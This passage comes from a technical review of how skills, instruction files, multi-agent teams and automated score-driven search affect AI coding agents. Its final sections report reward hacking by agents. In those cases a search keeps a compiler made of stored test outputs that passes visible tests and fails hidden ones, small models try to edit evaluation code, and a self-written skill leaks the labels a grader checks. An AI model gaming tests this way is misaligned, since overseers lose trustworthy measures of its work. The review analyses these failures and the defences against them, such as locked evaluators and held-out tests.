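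In some runs the skill clearly affected the result. For a task on the mass of a scanned object, the writer stated that the coordinates were in millimetres and built the conversion into a script. The solver ran the script without questioning it and submitted a mass wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The expert skill for the same task warns against assuming millimetres. In another case, Claude Code had already produced a correct file while writing the skill, but the instructions told it not to solve the task, and the run ended before a solver could submit anything.

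A self-written skill can also outperform expert guidance by giving away the answers to a particular task. On a task about fixing a web page, the writer had worked in the same environment that the grader would use, and its skill named the faulty components and the labels that the tests would check. The solver with this skill passed, while agents with the expert's general guidance failed.

### Longer skills and unsuitable skills

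The first version also concluded that focused skills work better than comprehensive documentation. The current results also suggest this, but the evidence is weak. Tasks with compact or standard-length skills gained 19.0 and 21.5 points, those with detailed skills gained 14.5, and those with the longest skills gained 0.7, though the last group has only five tasks. The groups also contain different tasks, and hard tasks may need longer explanations. Shortening a skill and rerunning the same tasks would be a better test.

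Expert skills lowered the pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks. Li and colleagues describe skills that prescribed a complicated method where a simple one would do, replaced a better approach the model would have chosen, or required software the agent couldn't debug. These skills lacked guidance on when their method was unsuitable, which Jiang and colleagues include in their definition. The losses were small. Each task had 54 attempts with skills and 54 without, so the largest drop, 7.4 percentage points, is a difference of four successes, and some of the 13 drops may be due to chance.

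### When agents must find skills for themselves

In most of these tests, someone had already picked the right skills. Liu and colleagues made picking them progressively harder on 84 of the benchmark's tasks, using a collection of about 34,000 public skills.

| Skills available | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert skills, agent told to load them all | 55.4% | 38.5% | 41.2% |
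| Expert skills, agent decides | 51.2% | 38.9% | 31.6% |
| Agent searches a collection that includes them | 40.1% | 33.5% | 26.7% |
| Agent searches a collection without them | 38.4% | 19.8% | 19.7% |
| None | 35.4% | 21.8% | 20.5% |

Claude's gain shrank from 20 points to 3. Even when the expert skills were directly available, Claude loaded all of them in only 49% of runs. With unrelated skills added to the list, that share dropped to 31% and the pass rate to 43.5%.

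When the collection did not include the expert skills, Kimi and Qwen scored slightly lower than they did with no skills. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that irrelevant skills mislead weaker models. But with three attempts at each task, the differences are about five successes out of 252 for Kimi and two for Qwen, which are too small to establish any harm.

As a remedy, the researchers had the agent try the task, judge which of the retrieved skills had been useful, and combine them into a new one before the scored attempt. This raised Claude's score from 40.1% to 48.2% when the collection included the expert skills, but left it at 37.9% when it did not. Rewriting seems to improve relevant skills but cannot replace missing ones. It also lowered Kimi's score from 33.5% to 26.7%, even with the expert skills in the collection. Some of Claude's gain may come from the extra attempt.

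### New information and extra instructions

The flood statistics skill contained information the model had not worked out for itself, while the advice to run more tests mostly added work. In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (July 2026), Khatri looked for this difference in ordinary programming work by examining why agents failed.

Khatri ran Claude Code on 15 tasks and Codex on 17, from three real Python repositories. The agents had no instruction file, the full AGENTS.md in every prompt, or a set of wiki pages they could consult when needed. In that order, Claude Code passed 53.3%, 55.6% and 55.6% of attempts, and Codex passed 58.8%, 56.9% and 52.9%. The sample is too small to rule out a moderate effect. Khatri calculates that the experiment had only a 57% chance of detecting even a true difference of 30 points, and that detecting 10 points reliably would take at least 120 tasks.

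The failures are more informative than the averages. In one task, the software had to renew a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that retried after a request failed. In another, the agent found the relevant rule in the code but connected the check incorrectly. An AGENTS.md file rarely contains anything that would prevent such mistakes. Khatri reran two near-misses with the real AGENTS.md files, and neither agent did better than it had without them.

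One line in the opshin compiler's instruction file did seem useful. It warns that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With the file in its prompt, Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and its working time fell from about 45 minutes to 34. The comparison covers only a handful of tasks, and Codex showed no such reduction. But the warning gave the agent not only an instruction but also information it couldn't easily get without running the tests.

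In *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation*, Polandra, Higo and Kula (2026) had agents rebuild five small Python libraries from instruction files alone. The files covered every combination of five kinds of content. Those with all five did not reliably produce better code, and the most useful kind depended on the model. Descriptions of functions gave Gemma 4 its highest rate of partly passing the tests, while steps for rebuilding the library gave GPT-5.4 its highest rate of passing them all.

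New information can also lower a score if the model has trouble using it. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation*, Zhou, Woo and colleagues (2026) asked coding assistants to write programs that evaluate other agents. A program counted as a success if it ran the first time and gave meaningful results. Each row of the table adds one thing to the row above, and each percentage is based on 40 programs.

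| What the assistant had | Sonnet 4.5 | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's source code | 60% | 45% |
| Also records of the agent's runs | 35% | 17.5% |
| Also a separate planning stage | 30% | 32.5% |
| Also skills for writing evaluations | 65% | 62.5% |

Traces, the records of an agent's runs, show what the agent did, which its source code can't. But the assistant had to write code to read their format, and that code often failed. Part of the drop is also misleading, because some programs written without traces succeeded by running on stand-in test data instead of the agent's real behaviour. A model judge preferred the programs written with traces about three-quarters of the time. Adding traces therefore looked harmful when programs were scored on whether they worked, but helpful when they were scored on whether they measured the right things.

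Planning alone had mixed effects on success, but it made the programs much longer. With Sonnet 4.5, the average length rose from 844 lines to 1,902, including report generators that were never called. With both planning and skills, the average was 289 lines.

The skills in the last row combined instructions with ready-made code for reading traces and a way to look up current software documentation. Without the documentation, Sonnet's success rate fell from 65% to 20%, because it used outdated names and commands that more reasoning could not have corrected. The trace-reading code seems to have mattered most on larger jobs. When Zhou and colleagues asked Sonnet for an evaluation with a single measure, it succeeded 55% of the time with traces alone and 60% with planning and skills added. For five measures, the rates were 30% and 65%.

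## Teams of agents compared with a single agent

Developers can also divide a task among several agents, each with its own instructions and context. In a large comparison led by researchers at Google, one team of agents raised the success rate on financial research from 35% to 63%, while another lowered it from 57% to 17% in a planning game. Agents in a team can search in parallel and check one another's work, but they share a budget, and the messages they exchange may leave out something important.

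### Common arrangements

The agents in a team often run on the same model and differ only in their prompts. Most teams use one of these arrangements or a mixture of them:

- *Independent agents* each attempt the whole task without contact. A program then takes a majority vote, a judge picks the best answer, or the program simply joins the outputs together.
- *A central coordinator*, such as Kimi K2.5's orchestrator, gives parts of the task to sub-agents and combines their results.
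- *Peer discussion*, or debate, has agents answer separately, criticise one another's answers and then settle on one.
- *Planner, actor and rater* are separate roles. The planner writes a plan, the actor carries it out with tools, and the rater accepts the result or sends it back.

In the refund example, a coordinator might have one sub-agent look up the order and another read the shop's policy. The agent that pays the refund then relies on their reports.

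### Gains on financial research, losses in a planning game

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares a single agent with four kinds of team: agents working independently, agents directed by a coordinator, agents that discuss the task as peers, and a hybrid in which a coordinator's sub-agents can also contact each other. The study tested 260 combinations of arrangement, model and benchmark, using six benchmarks and nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2 and Claude Sonnet families, all now well behind the frontier. Every arrangement used the same tools and task prompts.

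| Benchmark | One agent | Best reported team | Worst reported team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial research) | 34.9% | 63.1%, coordinator | about 55%, independent |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | 34.7%, peer discussion | about 21%, independent |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 66.4%, peer discussion | about 56%, independent |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | 35.0%, independent | 27.8%, coordinator |
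| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 52.2% | 51.1%, hybrid | 44.4%, independent |
| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 34.6%, hybrid | 17.0%, independent |

The paper reports these changes relative to the single agent's score, so its headline figures of +80.8% and −70.0% correspond to a gain of 28 percentage points and a loss of 40. The relative change averaged −0.3% across all teams and benchmarks.

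Judging from the logs, the two extremes probably differ because splitting up the work helped on Finance Agent but added unnecessary steps in PlanCraft. To make a diorite wall in PlanCraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into the crafting grid and crafted the item in three turns. In the team, the coordinator gave the recipe to one sub-agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third. The first two jobs didn't need sub-agents, because looking up a recipe is instant and every agent can see the inventory. On Finance Agent, the sub-agents researched news, company filings and business operations at the same time, while a single agent went through its sources one after another and covered fewer.

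The small differences are less certain. On SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, each combination attempted only 20 tasks, and the hybrid team's deficit on SWE-bench is about two attempts out of 160. The poor results for independent agents aren't evidence against voting, because the study's program joined the agents' outputs without comparing them.

Kim and colleagues report that every arrangement had the same average budget of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt, but total token use evidently differed. The team with a coordinator succeeded about as often as the single agent overall, but had less than a third as many successes per thousand tokens, which implies that it used about three times as many tokens. The extra computation may therefore explain some of the gain on Finance Agent, but the losses on PlanCraft occurred despite it.

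### How errors spread

When agents work independently, one agent's mistake goes straight into the combined output. A coordinator can notice that two sub-agents disagree, and peers can challenge a wrong figure before it reaches the final answer. Kim and colleagues used the logs to estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, and called this estimate error amplification. The table's last column uses its success rates to divide each arrangement's failure rate by the single agent's.

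| Arrangement | Average turns | Success rate | Error amplification | Relative failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 7.2 | 46.6% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent | 11.4 | 37.0% | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Peer discussion | 26.1 | 47.7% | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Coordinator | 27.7 | 46.3% | 4.4 | 1.01 |
| Hybrid | 44.3 | 45.2% | 5.1 | 1.03 |

Independent agents failed 18% more often than a single agent, so the 17.2 figure does not mean seventeen times as many wrong answers. The paper puts the ratio of failure rates at roughly 1.1 to 1.3.

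Checking reduced some kinds of error. The share of cases in which an agent forgot a fact it had already established was 16% to 25% for single agents, 24% for independent agents, 11% with peer discussion and 8% with a coordinator. The hybrid team had the most complicated communication, and 12.4% of its cases contained a coordination failure, such as a misread message or a conflict over who should do what, compared with 1.8% for the coordinator's team.

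More agents also need more messages. In tests with up to nine agents, the older Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked with fewer when the agents used peer discussion. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that teams building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent with about eight members. Total token use kept rising with team size, and token counts do not show whether the applications improved.

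### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues also conclude that extra agents stop paying once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. The figure comes from a regression in which the effect of adding agents depends on the single agent's success rate:

effect of more agents ∝ 0.040 − 0.236 · z,

where z is the number of standard deviations by which that success rate exceeds the average. The effect reaches zero at z = 0.17, which corresponds to about 45%. The direction matches the break-even formula for a checking step, which also favours weaker agents.

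The 0.040 coefficient is not distinguishable from zero, so the exact crossing point is too uncertain to be given much weight. The 0.236 coefficient is significant in the ordinary analysis (p = 0.004) but not when the analysis allows for results from the same benchmark being related (p = 0.105). Kim and colleagues call this saturation effect their most robust finding, but a different coefficient is the one that remains significant in the stricter analysis, and it shows only that configurations tend to do better on tasks where the single agent does well.

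On SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark fitted the 45% threshold. With 20 tasks each, some of that agreement may be regression to the mean, because a single agent that scored above 45% by luck will tend to look better than its team. The benchmark averages also contain exceptions. Peer discussion gained 3.5 points on Workbench, although the single agent already scored 63%, and the coordinator lost 6.6 points on Terminal-Bench, although the single agent scored only 34%.

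A test on three newer models gave mixed support. On BrowseComp-Plus, using the best team instead of a single agent raised GPT-5.2's score from 45% to 48%, Gemini 3.0 Pro's from 36% to 50% and Gemini 3.0 Flash's from 34% to 48%. GPT-5.2 had the highest single-agent score and the smallest gain, which fits the pattern. But the full regression, which had correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of held-out combinations in the original data, wrongly predicted that the hybrid team would be best for each of the three newer models.

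### A divided budget and lost information

The simplest drawback of a team is that each agent has fewer tokens for reasoning. If three agents divide 4,800 tokens equally, each gets 1,600 and uses some of them to read and write messages. This does little harm when the parts of a task are separate. But in PlanCraft, each step depends on the one before, so an agent needs to follow the whole chain.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave a single agent and five kinds of team the same limit on thinking tokens, and varied that limit directly. The questions require combining several facts, and a model judge compared each response with the known answer. The table shows average accuracy for four models on two sets of questions. In the sequential team, each agent solves one step and passes a message to the next.

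| Thinking-token limit | One agent | Sequential team | Debate | Independent workers and a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

The independent workers were 8.5 points behind the single agent with 1,000 tokens and almost level with 10,000, as one would expect if their main problem was a divided budget. The sequential team stayed 3.9 points behind at both limits. Since more tokens did not narrow that gap, lost information is a more likely cause than a divided budget. The teams' lead at 100 tokens is weak evidence that teamwork helps, because the models barely reason with so few tokens, and Gemini models wrote more under the same nominal limit when a team called them several times.

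Tran and Kiela explain the loss of information with a result called the data processing inequality. Let Y be the right answer, C everything the single agent can read, and M a message written from C. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can't reveal more about the answer than the text it summarises, so an ideal reader would do at least as well with the full text. The argument doesn't apply when sub-agents use tools to find facts that the single agent never saw, as they could on Finance Agent. Real models also read imperfectly. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the context with random tokens, the sequential team did better than the single agent. With 30% replaced, the single agent was still ahead.

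In the logs for Gemini 2.5 Flash with 1,000 tokens, the single agent answered 124 questions correctly that the sequential team got wrong, and the team answered 72 correctly that the single agent got wrong. On 23 of those 124 questions, the right answer appeared in the team's reasoning but not in its final response. The same happened to the single agent on 9 of the 72. The team also considered about twice as many people, places and other entities as the single agent, and sometimes drifted from the question.

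Even reliable hand-offs add up. As an illustration, suppose each hand-off keeps everything the next agent needs with probability h, independently of the others, and that any loss ruins the result. After k hand-offs, the chance that nothing is missing is

hᵏ.

If each hand-off between agents independently has a 95% chance of succeeding, the chance that all of them succeed is 86% for three hand-offs, 77% for five and 60% for ten. To match a single agent that succeeds 60% of the time, a team with three hand-offs must do the rest of its work correctly 70% of the time. A check that repaired four-fifths of failed hand-offs would raise the success rate of each hand-off to 99%, and the chance that all ten succeed to 90%, provided the check caused no new errors.

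### Errors that pass a check, and checks that reject good work

Later agents often treat an earlier agent's output as established. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting pipeline that gave a confident probability even though an earlier stage had supplied weak evidence, which no later stage checked. In another case, checking was itself harmful, because criticism from peers suppressed one agent's correct minority view.

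A rater can do the same to a correct answer. If it misreads the shop's policy and rejects a valid refund, the planner has to look for a fault that doesn't exist, and the actor may reverse the refund. Even if the final answer is still correct, the extra round uses turns and tokens.

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues examined seven multi-agent frameworks and sorted their failures into 14 types. About 44% were system design failures, a category that includes agents ignoring the task's requirements. Another 32% arose between agents, for example when one withheld information or disregarded another's input. The remaining 24% were verification failures, such as stopping too early or approving a wrong result.

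These shares count failures and don't measure how many points each one lost. They also don't show how many of the failures come from using a team, since a single agent can ignore its instructions or stop early too. But Cemri and colleagues also raised the success rate of ChatDev, a team of agents that play the roles in a software company, by changing its design. The model's ability therefore did not account for all of ChatDev's failures.

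Verification failures may be rarer than design failures but more damaging. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), a study of agents that carry out investigations, incorrect verification separated failed runs from successful ones better than any other type of failure. With Gemini 3 Flash, it occurred in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because an agent can only approve a wrong result if it has produced one.

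### One agent playing every role

A single agent can perform all the roles that a team would divide among several agents. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) tested an agent that receives each role's instructions in turn within one conversation. The agent can read everything it wrote in earlier roles, so it doesn't need a summary of that work. It performed about as well as teams built on the same model across benchmarks in coding, maths, question answering and travel planning. Most of the tests used GPT-4o mini.

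The single agent also cost less. A model can reuse its stored calculations for text it has already processed, while separate agents usually process the shared text again. If adding a planner and a reviewer raises the score, a developer should therefore try both roles in one conversation before paying for a team.

A single model can't imitate a team whose members use different models, but mixing models doesn't always raise scores. When Kim and colleagues mixed stronger and weaker models on BrowseComp-Plus, teams with a coordinator scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams using only the stronger model, while mixed teams with peer discussion scored 2 points higher.

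### Structure and stronger models on GAIA

If stronger models need less help, their scores should vary less between scaffolds. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, registered this prediction before collecting data and tested it on GAIA, a set of questions that require web research, file reading and multi-step reasoning. Five models attempted 53 easier and 86 harder questions, three times each, in three scaffolds. The first, ReAct, is a single agent that alternates between reasoning and acting. The second uses a planner, an actor and a rater. In the third, a planner writes one plan for an executor to follow.

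The table gives accuracy on the harder questions. A software fault ended 314 attempts, all with Anthropic models in the two structured scaffolds. Where a cell has two figures, the first counts those attempts as wrong and the second leaves them out.

| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor, rater | Planner, then executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 42.6%, 50.7% | 22.5%, 24.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 62.0%, 74.4% | 59.7%, 71.0% |
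| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 69.8%, 83.7% | 65.5%, 82.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% |

Opus, the most capable of the three Anthropic models, gained the most from the planner, actor and rater. It gained 14 points with the faulty attempts included and 28 without them. The 28-point figure may overstate the gain, because the fault occurred after the scaffold had removed old web addresses from the context and so probably affected long attempts at difficult questions more often.

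The prediction therefore failed on the harder questions. It held on the easier ones when Starace left out the faulty attempts. There, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. The opposite rule is also unreliable, because on the harder questions GPT-5.5 had both the highest ReAct score and the smallest gap between scaffolds, 6 points.

Some of the gain over ReAct may come from different tools. The ReAct agent had a web browser that it operated page by page, while both structured scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. On the harder questions, ReAct made 22 tool calls per attempt, compared with 9 and 6 for the structured scaffolds, the reverse of the overhead Kim and colleagues measured. Opus gained almost as much from the scaffold with a single plan as from the one with a rater, which would also fit an advantage from their shared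 tools.

The comparison between the two structured scaffolds is cleaner because they had identical tools. Compared with a fixed plan, Haiku did about twice as well when a rater could send work back and the planner could revise its plan. On the easier questions, Haiku scored 45.9% with ReAct and 22.6% with the fixed plan. Gemini did 11 points worse with the rater than with the fixed plan, and GPT-5.5 did 4 points worse. Starace added the rater and the chance to replan together, so these losses could come from rejected good answers, needless new plans or both. The rater also raised Gemini's cost per correct answer on the harder questions from $0.23 to $0.41.

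## Automated search against a fixed score

In the experiments so far, people chose which planners, raters and tools to add, but a search program can make these choices instead. It has an agent change some code or a scaffold, scores the result, keeps the change if the score went up, and repeats. The search can find real improvements overnight, but it can also collect changes that raised the score by luck or by exploiting the test. An ordinary score does not reward removing the code these changes add.

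### Autoresearch and its simplicity rule

In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, in which an agent tries to improve the training of a small language model on one graphics processor. The agent edits train.py, a file of about 630 lines that contains the model and its training loop. It may not edit prepare.py, which contains the data preparation and the evaluation. A person writes the agent's instructions in a third file, program.md.

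Each experiment trains the model for five minutes and then measures bits per byte, roughly how many bits the model needs to encode each byte of text it hasn't trained on. If the figure is lower than the best so far, the agent keeps its change. Otherwise it restores the old code. An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement's *autoresearch* (2026) points out that giving every experiment the same time makes very different changes comparable, and that one processor can run about 100 experiments in a night.

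Karpathy also instructs the agent to weigh each gain against the code it adds. A gain of 0.001 is "probably not worth it" if it takes 20 lines of hacky code, but the agent should keep the same gain if it comes from deleting code, as well as any change that leaves the score about equal and makes the code much simpler. The first example implies a penalty of at least 0.00005 per added line. The score doesn't include this penalty, so it only matters if the agent follows the instruction.

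Garry's List reproduces a chart from the project that shows 83 experiments, of which the agent kept 15. *‘The Karpathy Loop’* (Kahn, 2026) describes a longer run of 700 experiments over two days, which produced 20 improvements. Applied together to a larger model, the 20 changes cut its training time by 11%. This was a kind of fresh test, and changes that had improved the score only by luck would probably have failed it. The result doesn't show that each of the 20 was useful, and the project published no analysis of how much scores vary between identical runs.

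### How luck adds code

Suppose a search tries 100 variants that are all equally good, and measures each once with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, about the rerun noise on SWE-bench Verified. The highest of 100 normally distributed measurements is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the best variant looks

2.5 × 1.5 ≈ 3.8 points

better than it is. If every variant really passes 60% of tasks, the winner appears to pass about 63.8%. A fresh test brings it back to 60% on average, but the search has already kept the winner's code. With 10 variants the illusion is 2.3 points, and with 1,000 it is 4.9.

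Usually some variants really are better. If their true quality varies with standard deviation τ and the measurement noise is σ, the average share of the winner's apparent lead that is real is

τ² / (τ² + σ²).

If the candidates' true quality has a standard deviation of τ = 1 point and the scoring noise has a standard deviation of σ = 1.5 points, true quality accounts for 31% of the variance in scores. On average, the top scorer among 100 candidates then scores 4.5 points above the mean, but its true quality is only 1.4 points above the mean.

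A search that keeps every new record collects several lucky changes along the way. Among equally good variants, the tenth has a one-in-ten chance of beating the previous nine, and so on, so the expected number of records in n runs is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n.

For 83 runs this is about 5, counting the first. The autoresearch run kept 15 of 83, which suggests that many of its improvements were real. Some may still have been luck, because each real improvement gives later changes a new score to beat by chance.

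If agents propose more additions than deletions, these lucky wins make the code longer. They also make progress harder, because when the recorded best is 3.8 points too high, the search will usually reject a later change that really improves the score by 1 point, unless it measures the current best again.

### Gains that don't carry over

Repeated measurements reduce the effect of luck but can't correct a score that measures the wrong thing. In the ICLR workshop paper *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) compared the visible score that guided a search with a hidden score closer to the real goal. In 43 tasks from KernelBench, agents tried to speed up kernels, small programs that do one calculation on a graphics processor. The visible score was the speed of the kernel alone, and the hidden score was the speed of training a whole model with it.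 In ten problems from ALE-Bench, on subjects such as packing and scheduling, the visible score used a few test cases and the hidden score used the full set.

Each search ran for 100 steps. The researchers counted a case as reward hacking if the visible score improved and the hidden one did not. The table gives the share of such cases for the basic search.

| Model | KernelBench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
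| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 70.5% | 55.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0% | 33.3% |

Across all five configurations of the agent, the shares were 73.8% and 46.8%. On KernelBench, the gap between the share of tasks with a visible gain and the share with a real gain grew from 26.4 percentage points at step 10 to 57.8 at step 100.

This definition of reward hacking also includes honest work. If training spends 2% of its time in a kernel, making that kernel twice as fast saves only 1% of training time, which can be lost in timing noise. The figures therefore measure how often gains failed to carry over, not how often an agent exploited the test.

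The other four configurations added a step in which the model reviewed the search history for signs of exploitation, and its verdict went into later prompts.

| When the model reviewed its work | KernelBench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After 10% of steps, at random | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After 15% of steps, at random | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After 20% of steps, at random | 79.9% | 53.6% |
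| After each new best score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

A benefit that appears at 15% but not at 10% or 20% is hard to explain and may not repeat. When each new best result was reviewed, there was less hacking on KernelBench but more on ALE-Bench. The search still selected results by the same visible score in every configuration.

The same team's *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 larger programming tasks, from a JSON parser to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the hidden tests combine them. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap between visible and hidden results grew with program size. Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code.

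In one run, the agent had to write a C compiler. The search found a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It then selected a 2,900-line table of stored outputs for the visible test programs, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, features worked separately but not together, as in a database program that passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. An agent that lacked the skill to combine the features would produce the same gap between visible and hidden scores.

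The search method had a less consistent effect. Claude Code's gap was between 43 and 48 points with all three methods tested, including one modelled on autoresearch. Codex had its largest gap with that method, and OpenCode had its largest with a tree search.

Hacking can fall as automated search continues. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), an automated search repeatedly rewrote an agent's scaffold and selected versions by a grade. On kernel tasks not used for selection, the hacking rate was 55% for the original agent, 39% for a later version and 32% for an even later one. The paper does not identify which changes lowered the rate.

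### Noise and overfitting in MLE-bench

MLE-bench enters agents in past competitions from Kaggle, a site where contestants train models and a hidden test set decides the medals. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) reports that combining better search methods with better ways of changing a solution raised the medal rate on the benchmark's lite version from 39.6% to 47.7%. These agents chose their final entry by its validation score, measured on data set aside from training. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, reports that choosing by test score would have raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points. Part of that difference is luck, because picking the highest test score favors solutions that happened to do well on the test data.

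Earlier work had found that results got worse when such searches ran longer, and attributed this to overfitting, where solutions fit quirks of the validation data. Hambardzumyan and colleagues suspected noise instead. The agents chose their own validation data and reported their own scores, so a solution could win because of an easy split or a bug in its evaluation code. In one case, a bug produced perfect validation scores and ruined the rest of the search.

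AIRA2 fixes the data split before the search starts and scores every solution outside the agent's reach. One set of examples guides the search and another decides the final choice. The agent's average leaderboard position, where 100 is best, rose from 71.8 after 24 hours to 76.0 after 72. Without the new evaluation it went from 56.8 to 56.3. (The paper's text puts the benefit at 13.0 and 18.4 points, slightly less than these table figures imply.)

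Using the data that had guided the search to choose the final solution worked almost as well as using unseen data. If the search had overfitted badly, unseen data would have worked clearly better. This supports the noise explanation, but AIRA2 fixed the splits, hid the answers and took over the scoring together, so the experiment can't separate the effect of lucky splits from that of faulty self-reports.

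*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) also found little overfitting. Agents based on Claude Opus searched for better models on eight datasets for up to several hundred iterations, and their validation results stayed close to results on unseen data. The agents did as well or slightly better when the evaluator's only feedback was whether each model had beaten the best so far.

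With such yes-or-no feedback, one can limit how misleading the validation score can be. Suppose the search makes T attempts and has just found its j-th improvement. The number of possible histories is N = (T − 1 choose j − 1), and with n validation examples the error in measured accuracy is at most

√( ln(2N/δ) / (2n) ),

except with probability δ. For the seventh improvement in 50 attempts, with 5,000 examples and δ = 0.05/7, the limit is 4.7 percentage points. With 500 examples, the size of SWE-bench Verified, it is 15 points. Typical errors are much smaller than this worst case, but the formula shows why a search that is safe on a large validation set may not be safe on a few hundred coding tasks.

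### Code that agents extend repeatedly

Code can also deteriorate when no search is selecting on a score. In *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), an agent writes a program and then extends its own code as new requirements arrive. It never sees the tests. The benchmark has 36 problems with 196 stages in total, and two measures of code quality:

- Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 wasteful patterns.
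- Erosion is the share of the program's complexity that sits in functions with a complexity score above 10. The score, called cyclomatic complexity, counts independent paths through a function, and each function's weight is its score times the square root of its length in lines.

Verbosity rose in 75.5% of runs and erosion in 77%. In one program written by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight stages, partly because the agent copied nearly identical code for each of seven options instead of writing one helper function.

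Orlanski and colleagues compared the agents' code with 473 Python projects on GitHub. Average verbosity was 0.44 for the agents and 0.19 for the projects, and average erosion was 0.68 for the agents and 0.34 for the projects. Erosion rose over time in 53% of the projects. The verbosity comparison may be unfair to the agents, because the researchers based some of the verbosity patterns on wasteful code that agents tend to write.

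No agent solved a whole problem. The share of stages that passed the core tests fell from 64.6% at the start to 35.5% at the end, while the cost of each stage more than doubled. Later requirements may be harder, so the drop doesn't prove that the messy code caused the failures.

The experiment also included two other prompts, one that listed wasteful habits to avoid and one that asked for a written plan first. The table shows the results for GPT-5.5, which had the highest pass rate with the plain prompt.

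| Prompt | Stages passing every test | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
| Avoid wasteful code | 9.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 | $1.68 |
| Plan first | 8.2% | 0.29 | 0.25 | $1.61 |

Asking for cleaner code therefore made the code cleaner, but fewer stages passed. With the same request, GPT-5.4 lost 1.5 points and GPT-5.3 Codex lost none. The plain-prompt figures come from each model's best run, which may exaggerate the losses. Both prompts mainly improved the code at the start, and in most cases its quality still declined as the agent extended it. A simplicity rule like Karpathy's may have similar limits if it is only an instruction.

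### Held-out tests and locked evaluators

A held-out test can reveal both luck and overfitting, provided nobody uses it to choose between variants. If developers keep resuming the search until the held-out result improves, they are searching against that test too.

The test must also resemble the real task. Testing more kernels in isolation would not have revealed that a faster kernel did not speed up training. Adding such realistic tests to the visible score does not always help. When Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to SpecBench's visible set, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 for an SQL database but grew by 25 points for the C compiler.

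Bertran and colleagues suggest another check. A second agent gets a short description of the winning method and the training data, but not the validation data, and tries to reproduce the result. In ordinary searches, 32-token descriptions were enough at 38 of 41 points. In another test, agents had direct access to the validation data and were told to maximise the score by any means. At 38 of 102 points, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on unseen data. Given 128-token descriptions, the second agent reproduced none of these 38 results. It also failed to reproduce 6 of the other 64, so the check can reject a sound method, perhaps because the description left out a necessary detail.

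In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) found that small open models tried to alter the evaluation code in about half of their runs when they could edit it. Scoring with a protected copy blocked all of these attempts but increased running time by 25% to 31%. A protected copy would not have stopped the lookup-table compiler, which got its 97% from an unaltered evaluator.

Google gives similar advice for AlphaEvolve, its system for improving programs by repeated mutation and selection. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* recommends keeping the scoring code in a file the model can't access and checking for programs that finish in microseconds, which have probably stored the answer. It also recommends fixed random seeds and a held-out test for the winners. A fixed seed gives the same program the same score every time, but the search can select a program that happens to suit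 that seed, so the held-out test is still needed.

### Thresholds and complexity penalties

A search can reject gains that are small enough to be noise. If the old and new versions each get one run with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 2.1. To accept only 5% of worthless changes, the search must require a gain of at least 3.5 points. That threshold also rejects a change truly worth 2 points about three-quarters of the time.

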